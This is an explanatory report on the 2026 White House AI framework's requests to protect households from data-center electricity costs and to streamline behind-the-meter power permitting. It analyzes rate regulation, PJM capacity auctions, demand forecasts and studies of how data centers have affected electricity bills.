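# Data-center electricity costs and permitting in the 2026 White House AI framework

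## What does the framework ask Congress to do for communities?

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, is a four-page list of recommendations to Congress for federal laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Its seven parts cover children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, workers, and the power of states to make their own AI laws. The part on communities, "Safeguarding and Strengthening American Communities", starts with electricity because AI runs in data centers, which use a lot of it.

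Those buildings are data centers, which house servers, storage devices and network equipment. The largest, called hyperscale, hold at least 5,000 servers, and some occupy a million square feet or more. Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computers and about 40% runs the cooling, according to Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service primer. They cite a Department of Energy study which found that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of all US electricity, and projected a share of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly people will adopt AI or how efficient the hardware and software will become, and developers may never build much of what they have announced. Fifteen states accounted for 80% of data centers' electricity use in 2024, and Virginia was the only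 state where data centers used more than a fifth of the power.

### The five requests

The White House first asks Congress to ensure that "residential ratepayers" (households that pay a utility for electricity) "do not experience increased electricity costs" because of new AI data centers. It makes this request in accordance with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement that seven technology companies made on March 4, 2026 to pay the full cost of the power and grid equipment their data centers need.

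The framework also asks Congress to streamline federal permitting, the approvals that builders must get from federal agencies, so that AI developers can build or buy "on-site and behind-the-meter power generation". Behind-the-meter power goes from a power plant to the data center without passing through the utility's grid. The White House expects this change to speed up construction and make the grid more reliable.

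The framework asks Congress to "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against fraudsters who use AI to impersonate others and prey on vulnerable people such as the elderly. This request includes no new crime and no duty for the companies whose tools the fraudsters use.

On national security, the White House asks Congress to ensure that "the appropriate agencies" have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, can do and what that means for national security. The agencies should also plan how to mitigate any concerns, in part by consulting the models' developers. The White House does not name the agencies or ask for compulsory testing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the risks of frontier AI are not a major focus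 of the White House framework.

Finally, Congress should offer small businesses grants, tax incentives and technical assistance so that more of them use AI.

All of these sentences use "should", but some call for more than others. The requests on household costs and national security use "ensure", which calls for a result. "Streamline" and "augment" call only for some progress, so almost any bill on the subject could satisfy them.

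### What the cost request leaves open

Taken literally, the promise to households is ambitious, because it allows no increase, however small. But it covers only "residential" customers, which leaves out shops, farms, factories and hospitals. A regulator could comply by keeping household bills flat and moving costs onto local businesses. That would fit poorly with the White House's statement, at the start of the same part, that AI development should strengthen small businesses.

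The administration has not been consistent about who should be protected from data centers' electricity costs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), a press release issued the same day as the framework, says that "ratepayers should not foot the bill for data centers", without mentioning households. The text of the pledge, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), includes a commitment to protect "American consumers" from price hikes. But in President Trump's proclamation on the pledge, printed as the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies guarantee only that their energy needs will not raise "household electricity costs". A bill's drafters would have to choose one of these wordings.

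The request is also limited to new data centers, so it excludes those already running. It is unclear from the text whether a new hall on an old site would count. The framework does not define "AI data center", although the same building can run AI models alongside ordinary cloud storage. Household bills go up for many reasons, so to attribute an increase to a data center, somebody would have to estimate what a family would have paid if the data center had never opened.

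Two law firms read the sentence as a request to write the pledge into law. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes it as a call on Congress to enact the pledge. Holland & Knight's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a call to codify the pledge and so require technology companies to supply or pay for their data centers' electricity. That is a reasonable guess at the intention, but the recommendation is worded more loosely and concerns what households end up paying, whereas the pledge concerns what companies pay. A company could pay for all of its own power plants and wires and still raise its neighbors' bills if its demand pushed up the market price of power.

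The White House does not say how Congress should prevent this, and it names no agency to carry out the recommendation and no penalty for failure. Crossan and colleagues note that the whole framework leaves statutory design and enforcement to lawmakers. This is a large omission for electricity costs because no federal agency sets the prices households pay.

### Requests that bind nobody

The framework has no legal force, so technology companies and Congress are free to ignore it. It is neither a regulation nor an executive order, as CSET points out, and it contains no instructions for federal agencies. The administration hoped to work with Congress "in the coming months" on a bill that the president could sign.

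Two days before the framework's release, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a 291-page draft with many more duties for AI developers, including a formal program to evaluate advanced systems. On the day of the release, Representative Don Beyer and four other House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the executive order that led to the framework. CSET thought Congress was unlikely to pass the framework as written and described it as the opening move in a negotiation.

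President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It is mainly about stopping the states from regulating AI in fifty different ways. Congress had already failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. It also directed two White House advisers, one for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, to draft a recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt (override) conflicting state laws. The order contains nothing about electricity bills, only a passing remark that a national framework should ensure that "communities are safeguarded".

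It did, however, bar the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The exception in the framework's final part is narrower. The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to spare "State zoning laws, including state authorities, to determine the placement of AI infrastructure."

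Zoning determines where a building may go, not what its owner pays for electricity. The order's wording would have protected a state law that made data centers pay for new power lines. Such a law would probably survive under the framework's wording too, because it regulates very large electricity customers rather than AI, and because the framework would also spare "laws of general applicability". A law that singled out AI data centers by name would be less likely to survive. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence. A June 2026 draft by House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

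### Who sets the price of electricity

State laws matter so much here because, in the early 1900s, the states gave electric utilities local monopolies. Only one company could sell power in each territory, and in return it had to serve everyone there and get a state regulator's approval for its prices. Most utilities owned the power plants that generate electricity, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry it over long distances, and the low-voltage distribution lines that bring it to most homes and businesses.

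In the late twentieth century, state and federal policymakers opened electricity generation to competition in many parts of the country but left the wires a monopoly. Independent power plants there bid against each other in auctions that largely set the wholesale price. In most of these regions, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market across the territories of many utilities. The largest is PJM, which serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Northwest, the Southwest and the Southeast have no such operator.

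A household's electricity rate covers the costs of all three links, plus anything else the regulator has allowed the utility to charge for. Lawson and colleagues describe the division of authority in regions with competitive markets roughly as follows.

| Part of the rate | What it pays for | Who controls the price |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Power plants and fuel | Competing generators, under wholesale market rules that federal regulators oversee |
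| Transmission | High-voltage lines | Federal regulators, whose rates generally pass straight through to the customer |
| Distribution | Local lines | State or local regulators |
| Other approved costs | For example, help for low-income customers or environmental programs | State or local regulators |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the federal regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It has no authority over wholesale sales in most of Texas because the transmission system there does not exchange electricity with neighboring states. Elsewhere, a state utility regulator controls some costs, while others come from FERC and the wholesale market. The state regulator then approves retail rates, including how the total is divided among households, businesses and industry.

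The White House's request is awkward for Congress to carry out. FERC can influence what a new transmission line costs a utility's customers as a group, but state regulators decide how much of that cost goes on a family's bill, and they do not answer to Congress the way a federal agency does. Congress would therefore have to work through wholesale and transmission costs, persuade the states to act, or give federal regulators more authority than they have had.

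On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a large permitting and energy law. It directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and grid upgrades, as Edwards (2026) explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* when the Senate passed it. It also expands federal power to site and approve certain large transmission projects, according to Geman (2026) in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*.

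The boundary between state and federal authority over grid connections is also shifting. State regulators have traditionally governed how large customers connect to the grid, according to the National Law Review. But in October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to begin writing rules for connecting large customers, including AI data centers, to the transmission system.

### Three ways to power a data center

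Most data centers buy electricity from the local utility, and most developers would like to keep it that way. The electricity comes from the same mix of power plants and over the same lines that serve everyone else. But power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers, and some utilities have reportedly told developers that they must wait for service until new equipment is in place.

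Other developers sign a power purchase agreement, a contract with a particular power plant, which may be next door or hundreds of miles away. The plant feeds its electricity into the grid, and the data center takes electricity from the grid in a separate transaction. A contract with a distant wind farm can therefore help pay for new generation, but the data center still depends on the wires that serve its neighbors.

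Behind-the-meter generation is the only one of the three arrangements that bypasses the utility's grid. The plant stands on or near the data center's site and supplies it through a dedicated line. Either the data center's owner or another company may run the plant. Some of these plants can also send power to the grid when the data center does not need it. Unlike these plants, the backup generators that data centers typically keep for blackouts normally run for very few hours a year.

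The White House's permitting request concerns this behind-the-meter power, little of which exists so far. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, which found that a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use such power. By mid-2026, about 2 gigawatts was operating, or 2.2% of what developers had announced, which implies an announced total of roughly 90 gigawatts.

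## How can a data center change what its neighbors pay for electricity?

A data center that buys power from the local utility shares the cost of the utility's plants and wires with the homes around it. A new data center can lower those homes' bills by helping to pay for the existing grid, or raise them if the utility has to build new plants and lines to serve it. Where supply is tight, the extra demand also raises the market price of power for everyone.

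### Sharing the cost of the grid

A state regulator usually bases electricity rates on what the utility spends. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review published by Columbia University (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), describes the calculation. The regulator takes the value of the utility's plants, wires and other equipment, subtracts depreciation, and multiplies the result by an approved rate of return. It then adds operating expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. The utility may collect that total from its customers, partly through fixed monthly charges and partly through a price per kilowatt-hour.

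Much of a utility's total cost stays the same when customers use more power, because a transmission line costs about as much to own at half capacity as at full capacity. If sales grow faster than costs, the price of each kilowatt-hour can come down.

Here is a hypothetical example. A utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), which is 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges everyone 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a 600-megawatt data center opens. It runs almost around the clock and uses about 5 TWh a year. (The example ignores fuel and gives all customers the same price, which real utilities don't do.)

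If the upgrades needed to serve the data center cost $300 million a year, the utility has to recover $1.3 billion from 15 TWh of sales, and the average price falls to 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $133. If the upgrades cost $800 million a year instead, the average price rises to 12 cents and the same household pays $200 more. The household's bill stays the same if the upgrades cost $500 million a year, which is what the data center would pay for its 5 TWh at the old price of 10 cents.

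A new customer lowers the average price only if the extra plants and lines needed to serve it cost less per unit of electricity than the current average. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report the same condition and add that the effect on price also depends on how regulators divide costs among types of customer.

Whether a real data center is closer to the $300 million case or the $800 million case depends a lot on how much spare capacity the grid has. Lawson and colleagues explain that utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. For most of the rest of the year, the system has capacity to spare. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of the California utility PG&E, whose grid runs at only 45% of its capacity. The study estimated that each extra gigawatt of data centers could cut household bills there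 by 1% to 2%. A data center that can slow its computing or switch to backup power at peak times may require few grid upgrades, while one that runs at full power through a heat wave may require a new power plant.

New plants have become expensive. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff of New Jersey's utility regulator, compares a 2022 estimate of $1,100 per kilowatt for a gas plant with recent estimates as high as $3,000. At those prices, a 600-megawatt plant for the hypothetical data center would have cost $660 million to build in 2022 and would cost as much as $1.8 billion now, not counting fuel or power lines. This makes the unfavorable case more likely. But some utilities would have had to replace old plants anyway, and a large new customer then helps pay for the replacements.

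Another problem is working out who caused the cost of power lines. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility strengthens transmission lines many miles away to carry the extra power. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize a report which argues that utilities often classify such projects as reliability upgrades and spread the cost over all customers. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to object. But it can be difficult to show that a line benefits only one customer. In PJM, the largest grid operator, every option under discussion in October 2025 would have left all customers paying a share of the transmission upgrades for large data centers, according to a memo from Monitoring Analytics (2025), PJM's independent market monitor.

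### Charging the data center its incremental cost

A cost shift occurs when other customers pay costs that the data center caused. In the $800 million case, the data center pays $600 million at the average price of 12 cents, and its neighbors pay the remaining $200 million. A regulator could prevent this by charging the data center its incremental cost instead of the average price. The table shows how each hypothetical case would change.

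| Hypothetical case | Upgrades per year | Data center's use per year | Price if everyone pays the average | Other customers' price if the data center pays its full incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | None | None | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Cheap upgrades | $300 million | 5 TWh | 8.7 cents | 10 cents |
| Break-even | $500 million | 5 TWh | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Costly upgrades | $800 million | 5 TWh | 12 cents | 10 cents |
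| Demand falls short | $300 million | 1.7 TWh | 11.1 cents | 10 cents |

If the data center paid the incremental cost of its power, it would pay 16 cents per kilowatt-hour when upgrades are costly, and its neighbors would still pay 10 cents. When upgrades are cheap, it would pay only 6 cents, and its neighbors would lose the saving they get under average pricing. At the average price, the data center would pay $433 million for upgrades costing $300 million, and the extra $133 million would lower everyone else's price. A regulator who wanted to protect households from increases and preserve that saving could charge the data center the incremental cost or the average price, whichever is higher.

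In the last row, the utility spends $300 million a year on upgrades, but only a third of the expected demand appears. If everyone pays the average, the price rises to 11.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility instead charges the data center 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate that would have covered the upgrades at full use, it collects only $100 million. The other customers' price then rises to 12 cents if they have to cover the remaining $200 million. Their price stays at 10 cents only if the data center pays the full $300 million regardless of how much power it uses, which requires a contract with a minimum payment.

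### How a capacity auction sets one price for all

Incremental-cost pricing addresses what the utility spends on the data center. In regions with competitive markets, the neighbors' bills also depend on wholesale prices, which a data center can raise even if the utility builds nothing.

The simpler way a data center can raise its neighbors' costs is through the energy market. Power plants offer their output at a price for each period. The grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and pays every plant it runs the price offered by the last one it needs. When a data center adds demand, the operator may have to run a more expensive plant, and then every buyer in that market pays more.

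PJM, New York, New England and much of the Midwest also have capacity markets, which pay plants to be available in a future year. They exist because some plants run so rarely that energy sales alone would not keep them open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025), the buyers are utilities, which must secure enough capacity for their customers plus a reserve, and the sellers are mostly power plant owners.

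In PJM, the process starts with a forecast of peak demand, which PJM adjusts for the large data centers that utilities report they expect. PJM then simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns to find how much reserve would keep forced power cuts to about one day in ten years.

Most households pay the same rate when wholesale power is scarce as at any other time, so they have no reason to cut back then. PJM therefore draws a demand curve for capacity on their behalf. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the price on this curve is at its maximum when PJM can get only 99% of the capacity it requires, falls to half the maximum at 101.5%, and reaches zero at 106%.

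Sellers then state the lowest price they would accept. PJM counts only the capacity each type of plant is likely to contribute when the system is under strain. For one recent auction, it counted 100 megawatts of eight-hour batteries as 70 megawatts. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, continuing until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller gets the same clearing price, including owners of old plants who would have accepted far less. Utilities pay that price for their expected demand and pass the cost on to their customers. The price can be higher in an area if the lines into it are too congested to bring in more power.

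The curve is steep, so a small increase in demand can raise the price a lot. Suppose PJM has 101.5% of the capacity it needs, and the price is at half the maximum. If the requirement grows by about 2.5% and nobody can add supply, the same plants cover only 99% of it, and the price doubles. Something similar happened in PJM's auction for 2026/27, where including large new customers raised sellers' revenue by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%, according to Lahvis and colleagues.

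The hypothetical utility's original customers need 2,000 megawatts at peak. If the utility buys capacity in such an auction and the new data center helps push the clearing price up by $100 per megawatt-day, those customers pay an extra $73 million a year, or about 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their price rises from 10 cents to 10.7 even though the data center has paid the full cost of its own upgrades and buys its own capacity at the going rate. Customers of other utilities in the region also pay the higher capacity price, including those in places with no data centers.

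There are reasonable arguments for paying every seller the same price. Owners who know they will get the market price have an incentive to offer power at their true cost, and the profits of cheap plants should attract investors to build more of them. If the auction paid each seller its own asking price, sellers would try to guess the clearing price and ask for slightly less. Critics reply that consumers end up paying more to every existing plant to attract a few new ones.

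The critics have the stronger argument when new power plants can't start running in time, which is roughly PJM's situation. A data center can open within two or three years, while planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for conventional power plants. Makers of large gas turbines also have long backlogs. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, that only 7% of $163 billion in projected capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply.

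A data center could avoid this effect by bringing a new power plant with it. Monitoring Analytics (2025) proposed that the data center connect only once its plant is ready and that both enter the auction together, so that supply rises along with demand. The plant must not have sold capacity in any earlier PJM auction. A contract with an existing plant would not help much, since that plant was already serving other customers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that technology companies could not keep their March 2026 promise to protect consumers from price hikes under the PJM rules then in force. He wanted a separate auction for data centers that do not bring their own supply.

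Much of the country has no capacity market. In many states, utilities and their regulators forecast demand and decide together which plants to build. An expensive new plant in these states adds its own cost to rates but doesn't raise what older plants earn for their capacity. Charging data centers their incremental cost should therefore protect their neighbors more fully than it does in PJM.

### The price of natural gas

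Natural gas plants generate 43% of US electricity, and they are often the last plants a grid operator needs to meet demand, so the price of gas frequently sets the price of power. Many utilities also bill customers a separate charge that changes with fuel costs. Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that price spikes pass through to consumers, while reductions arrive more slowly and less sharply, partly because of regulatory delays and utilities' advance purchases of fuel.

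Data centers add to demand for gas. Lawson and colleagues report that the US Energy Information Administration expects gas use for electricity to grow more by 2050 than gas use in any other sector, largely because of data centers. How much this raises gas prices will depend on how easily producers and pipeline companies can supply more. No state regulator can charge one data center for a change in the price of gas across a region. A data center that generates its own power from gas still adds to this demand.

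### Paying for demand that may not arrive

A utility has to start building plants and lines that may last 40 or 50 years before it knows whether a data center will use all the power its developer asked for. If the data center uses less, a regulated utility can often recover the cost of the unneeded capacity from its customers, rather than its owners, over decades.

Data centers' demand for electricity has leveled off before. Their use grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then stayed below 2% of the US total through 2015 even as internet use spread, mostly because computing and cooling became more efficient.

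Capacity auctions can also make people pay for data centers that nobody has built, because PJM buys capacity based on forecasts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports Monitoring Analytics' finding that forecasts of future data centers raised prices in one auction by 61%, while data centers already operating or committed raised them by 4%. NRDC has warned that customers would owe the higher prices even if the data centers are never built, according to E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents that state's utility customers, made a similar complaint that also covered the transmission lines PJM plans from the same forecasts.

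PJM has since tightened its rules and now treats a large new customer's demand as "firm" only if the customer has made a financial commitment and also has, for example, a construction commitment or a long-term supply contract. It may leave other requests out of the forecasts it uses for auctions. Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In summer 2025, demand from large new customers was 14% above forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above in Dominion's territory, which is mostly in Virginia. In three other utilities' areas, the expected new demand did not appear.

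National projections are uncertain too. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Energy Department study that gave the 192 TWh figure for 2024, projects that data centers will use between 521 and 843 TWh in 2030. Its central estimate is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the US total. At that level, data centers would account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030.

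The study estimates electricity use by multiplying the projected number of installed servers and chips by the electricity each one uses in a year, then adding cooling and other overhead. Changing one assumption at a time gives different figures for 2030. The figure drops to 578 TWh if chip shipments are 15% lower than expected and to 590 TWh if AI chips last four years instead of five. It climbs to 782 TWh if servers that answer users' requests work harder and draw more power when idle. The chip forecasts are uncertain, since some recent ones for 2030 are as much as 50% below earlier ones, although each chip is now more powerful. The study also does not model shortages of equipment or grid power, so its estimate may be too high if developers cannot get what they need.

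Other forecasters disagree by hundreds of terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 to project about 430 TWh for 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, expects roughly 380 to 790 TWh in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

Even current use is uncertain, because nobody collects complete statistics. The Energy Institute, a professional body, estimated that US data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, Dan McCarthy reported in Canary Media. That is 63% more than the Energy Department study's figure for 2024. Growth can't plausibly explain the whole gap, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

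Many announced projects will be late or will never open. At the end of 2025, developers had plans for data centers needing 241 gigawatts, but only a third of the projects were under active development (Fortune, 2026). Goldman Sachs expected just 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. The research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects planned for 2026 would be delayed (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Those projects totaled at least 16 gigawatts worldwide, of which only 5 were under construction (Latitude Media).

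But this is weaker evidence against the demand projections than it looks. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of the grid capacity they request. At that rate, if developers completed only a third of the 241 gigawatts, those data centers would use roughly 350 TWh a year. Added to the 192 TWh that data centers used in 2024, that makes about 540 TWh, which is nearly triple the 2024 figure and already inside the study's range for 2030.

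Recent experience fits this pattern of many failures and fast growth. Grid operators in many parts of the country lowered their forecasts for summer 2026 because large customers were connecting more slowly than planned. The body that oversees grid reliability still expected peak demand to be 11 gigawatts higher than in 2025, mostly because of data centers. Grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, rose by 25% in 2025 and exceeded some of the highest forecasts, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

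Whatever the national total is, if a utility builds a power plant for a data center that ends up in another state, the utility's own customers may still have to pay for the plant.

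## Have data centers raised household bills so far?

Through 2024, data centers probably did not raise household bills in most of the country and may have lowered them slightly. In the PJM region, they have been raising bills since mid-2025, by very roughly $9 a month for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Most forecasts for 2030 are for increases, ranging from a few percent to more than half.

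### Electricity prices since 2019

Residential electricity rates have risen by 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones, according to Utility Dive. After adjusting for inflation, the average price across all customers was only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2019, and nearly all of that increase came in 2025, when the price rose by 2.6%.

The figures come from *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), an update by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. According to a summary by Lawson and colleagues, its main finding is that prices rose mostly because utilities spent more on the grid, largely to replace aging equipment and to withstand disasters. Natural gas prices, recovery from storms and wildfires, and state energy policies also contributed. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that wildfires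 add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to prices in California, and that recovery from the 2024 winter storms costs the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month.

LBNL also found that inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most. In North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, commercial and industrial demand grew substantially while household prices fell. But the pattern may be weakening. In Texas and Virginia, two of the biggest data center states, real prices fell in earlier years but rose in 2025, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

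This correlation doesn't show that data centers lowered anyone's bill. Developers look for cheap electricity, so they may have chosen states where prices were going to stay low anyway.

### Attempts to isolate the effect of data centers

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem by using the federal government's 1947 plan for interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables usually run along interstates, and data centers need fiber. Among states with similar populations and economic output, those with more miles of planned highway should therefore have attracted more data centers for reasons unrelated to their electricity prices. Economists call a factor used this way, here the planned highway mileage, an instrumental variable.

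Researchers estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 was half as large.

The size of this effect is doubtful. When the same researchers compared each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, a doubling was associated with a fall of only 0.3%. Another version, based on year-to-year changes, found no effect. Because the highway plan never changes, the main estimate has to compare different states within a region. Texas, California, New York and Florida are each their own region, so they contribute almost nothing to the result. Large, sparsely populated states also tend to have long highway networks for their population, and they might have cheap power for other reasons. The study is decent evidence that data centers did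 not cause a large nationwide increase before 2025, but weaker evidence that they caused a decrease.

A working paper by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech, however, suggests that data centers have raised prices in some counties. Using data from 2010 to 2024, they compared counties before and after their first data center opened with counties that had none. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that household prices rose by 3.6% and industrial prices by 6.6% in counties that share their utility with few others. In the remaining counties, the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant, perhaps because utilities spread their costs over many counties. The median data center in the study needed only 10 megawatts, a small fraction of what developers now propose, and counties that attract data centers may already be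 growing faster than the rest.

The evidence on wholesale prices is more consistent. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied prices at the points on the grid where data centers connected, focusing on congestion, the extra cost of supplying a place when the lines into it are full. In *Don't Blame the Data Centers* (May 2026), they report that congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after the first data center opened at a location, and an average of $1.45 across all openings. The larger figure is about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or $23 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours if it paid the full local increase. Lawson and colleagues list the study among those that found little effect on retail rates.

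*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by 3% to 5% on average nationally, and by much more in regions with large clusters of them. The estimate comes from modeling which power plants would run in each hour with and without data centers.

If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, a 3% to 5% increase in wholesale prices adds 1.5% to 2.5% to the bill. Sharing the cost of the wires with a large new customer could plausibly save the household that much. Data centers could therefore raise wholesale prices everywhere while leaving most household bills about the same.

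### Have other customers subsidized data centers?

Beer and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm E3, reviewed 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication.

Some of the evidence comes from E3's earlier work. Virginia's legislative audit commission hired E3 to study the state's data center market, the world's largest, and E3 found that data centers there were paying their share. In a study for Amazon, E3 found that the company's data centers paid four utilities an average of $3.4 million more per site than it cost to serve them, money the utilities could use to lower other customers' rates.

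The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reached a less reassuring conclusion about transmission. It identified 130 local projects, costing $4.36 billion, that utilities in seven PJM states planned in 2024 to connect data centers. The utilities described only six as costing other customers nothing. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis with almost the same total as proof that ratepayers were charged for these connections. Beer and colleagues are more cautious, because data centers may have covered some of the cost through special contracts that the planning documents do not show. That objection is fair, but it also weakens their own conclusion, because if public documents do not show who paid, a lack of evidence for a subsidy is only weak evidence that there was none.

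Even without a subsidy, data centers can raise the market price of power, as they have in PJM.

### What happened in PJM

The price in PJM's capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2025 was more than nine times the price for the year before. For the next three years, a cap that PJM had agreed with the region's governors held the price down to about $330 per megawatt-day.

The table lists clearing prices from Lahvis and colleagues alongside the cost to a hypothetical household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, the same proportions as in the earlier example.

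| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Capped? | Household's capacity cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No | $21 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No | $197 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes | $240 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | Yes | $243 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | Yes | $237 |

Even at these prices, PJM could not buy enough capacity. Its July 2026 auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability standard, according to PJM (2026), after a shortfall of about 6,500 megawatts in the previous auction. Another auction is due in December 2026.

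The cap has saved customers a lot of money. Without it, the price in the 2027/28 auction would have been nearly $530, Rivera Rivota and colleagues report. Monitoring Analytics estimated that the cap reduced the cost of that auction by $9.9 billion and the combined cost of the first two capped auctions by $13.1 billion, according to Utility Dive. But PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that a cap can discourage investment in new plants, which the region needs.

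Monitoring Analytics estimates data centers' share of capacity costs by comparing each auction with what would have happened if PJM had left data centers out of its demand forecast. By that measure, they were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in July 2026, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%, as Utility Dive reported. Data centers pay part of this themselves, since they need capacity too. Much of their share for 2027/28 comes from the forecasts of unbuilt data centers described earlier.

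Beer and colleagues separately analyzed the first big jump, between 2024/25 and 2025/26. They attributed about half of it to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to changes in market rules, retiring power plants and other factors. Their estimate is close to the market monitor's, although the data center industry paid for their study. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blames that year's shortage on "an unprecedented surge in data center load" combined with supply chain problems.

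The monitor attributes an 82.1% increase in the cost of the 2026/27 auction to data centers, which implies that the price would have been about $180 per megawatt-day without them, instead of $329. For the household in the table, the difference is roughly $107 a year, or $9 a month. For a household with a lot of air-conditioning, which might need 3 kilowatts of capacity, it would be about $160 a year.

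Some households pay less than this calculation suggests. PJM points out that customers are not exposed to the auction price if their utility owns power plants or has already bought capacity under a separate contract. But average bills in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland rose significantly in mid-2025, when the first of the high prices took effect.

### Why the findings differ

Most of the reassuring studies compare one state with another, so they cannot detect an increase that both states share. A data center in Virginia, for example, also raises capacity prices in New Jersey. If bills rose equally in both states, comparing them would attribute none of the increase to data centers.

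Watten and colleagues tested whether data centers affected prices in neighboring states. The estimate was slightly positive but not statistically significant, and the highway plan was a very weak predictor of data centers in those states. They also left out any effect on the national price of natural gas, which they expect was small because power for data centers accounted for only about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024.

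A state with few data centers can be affected more than one with many. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) notes that wholesale prices affect rates more in the Northeast because utilities there do not own power plants. The consulting firm concluded that data centers had triggered retail rate increases in only one case.

Watten and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, five months before PJM's first high capacity price took effect. Rates typically change only every few years, so a utility's spending in 2024 may not appear on bills until later. E3 warned in its study for Virginia that during such a delay, a fast-growing group of customers could pay too little while everyone else pays too much.

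Earlier data centers also joined a grid with spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar could make new supply more expensive and reverse the effect. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) similarly concludes that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that the number of data centers now planned may change that.

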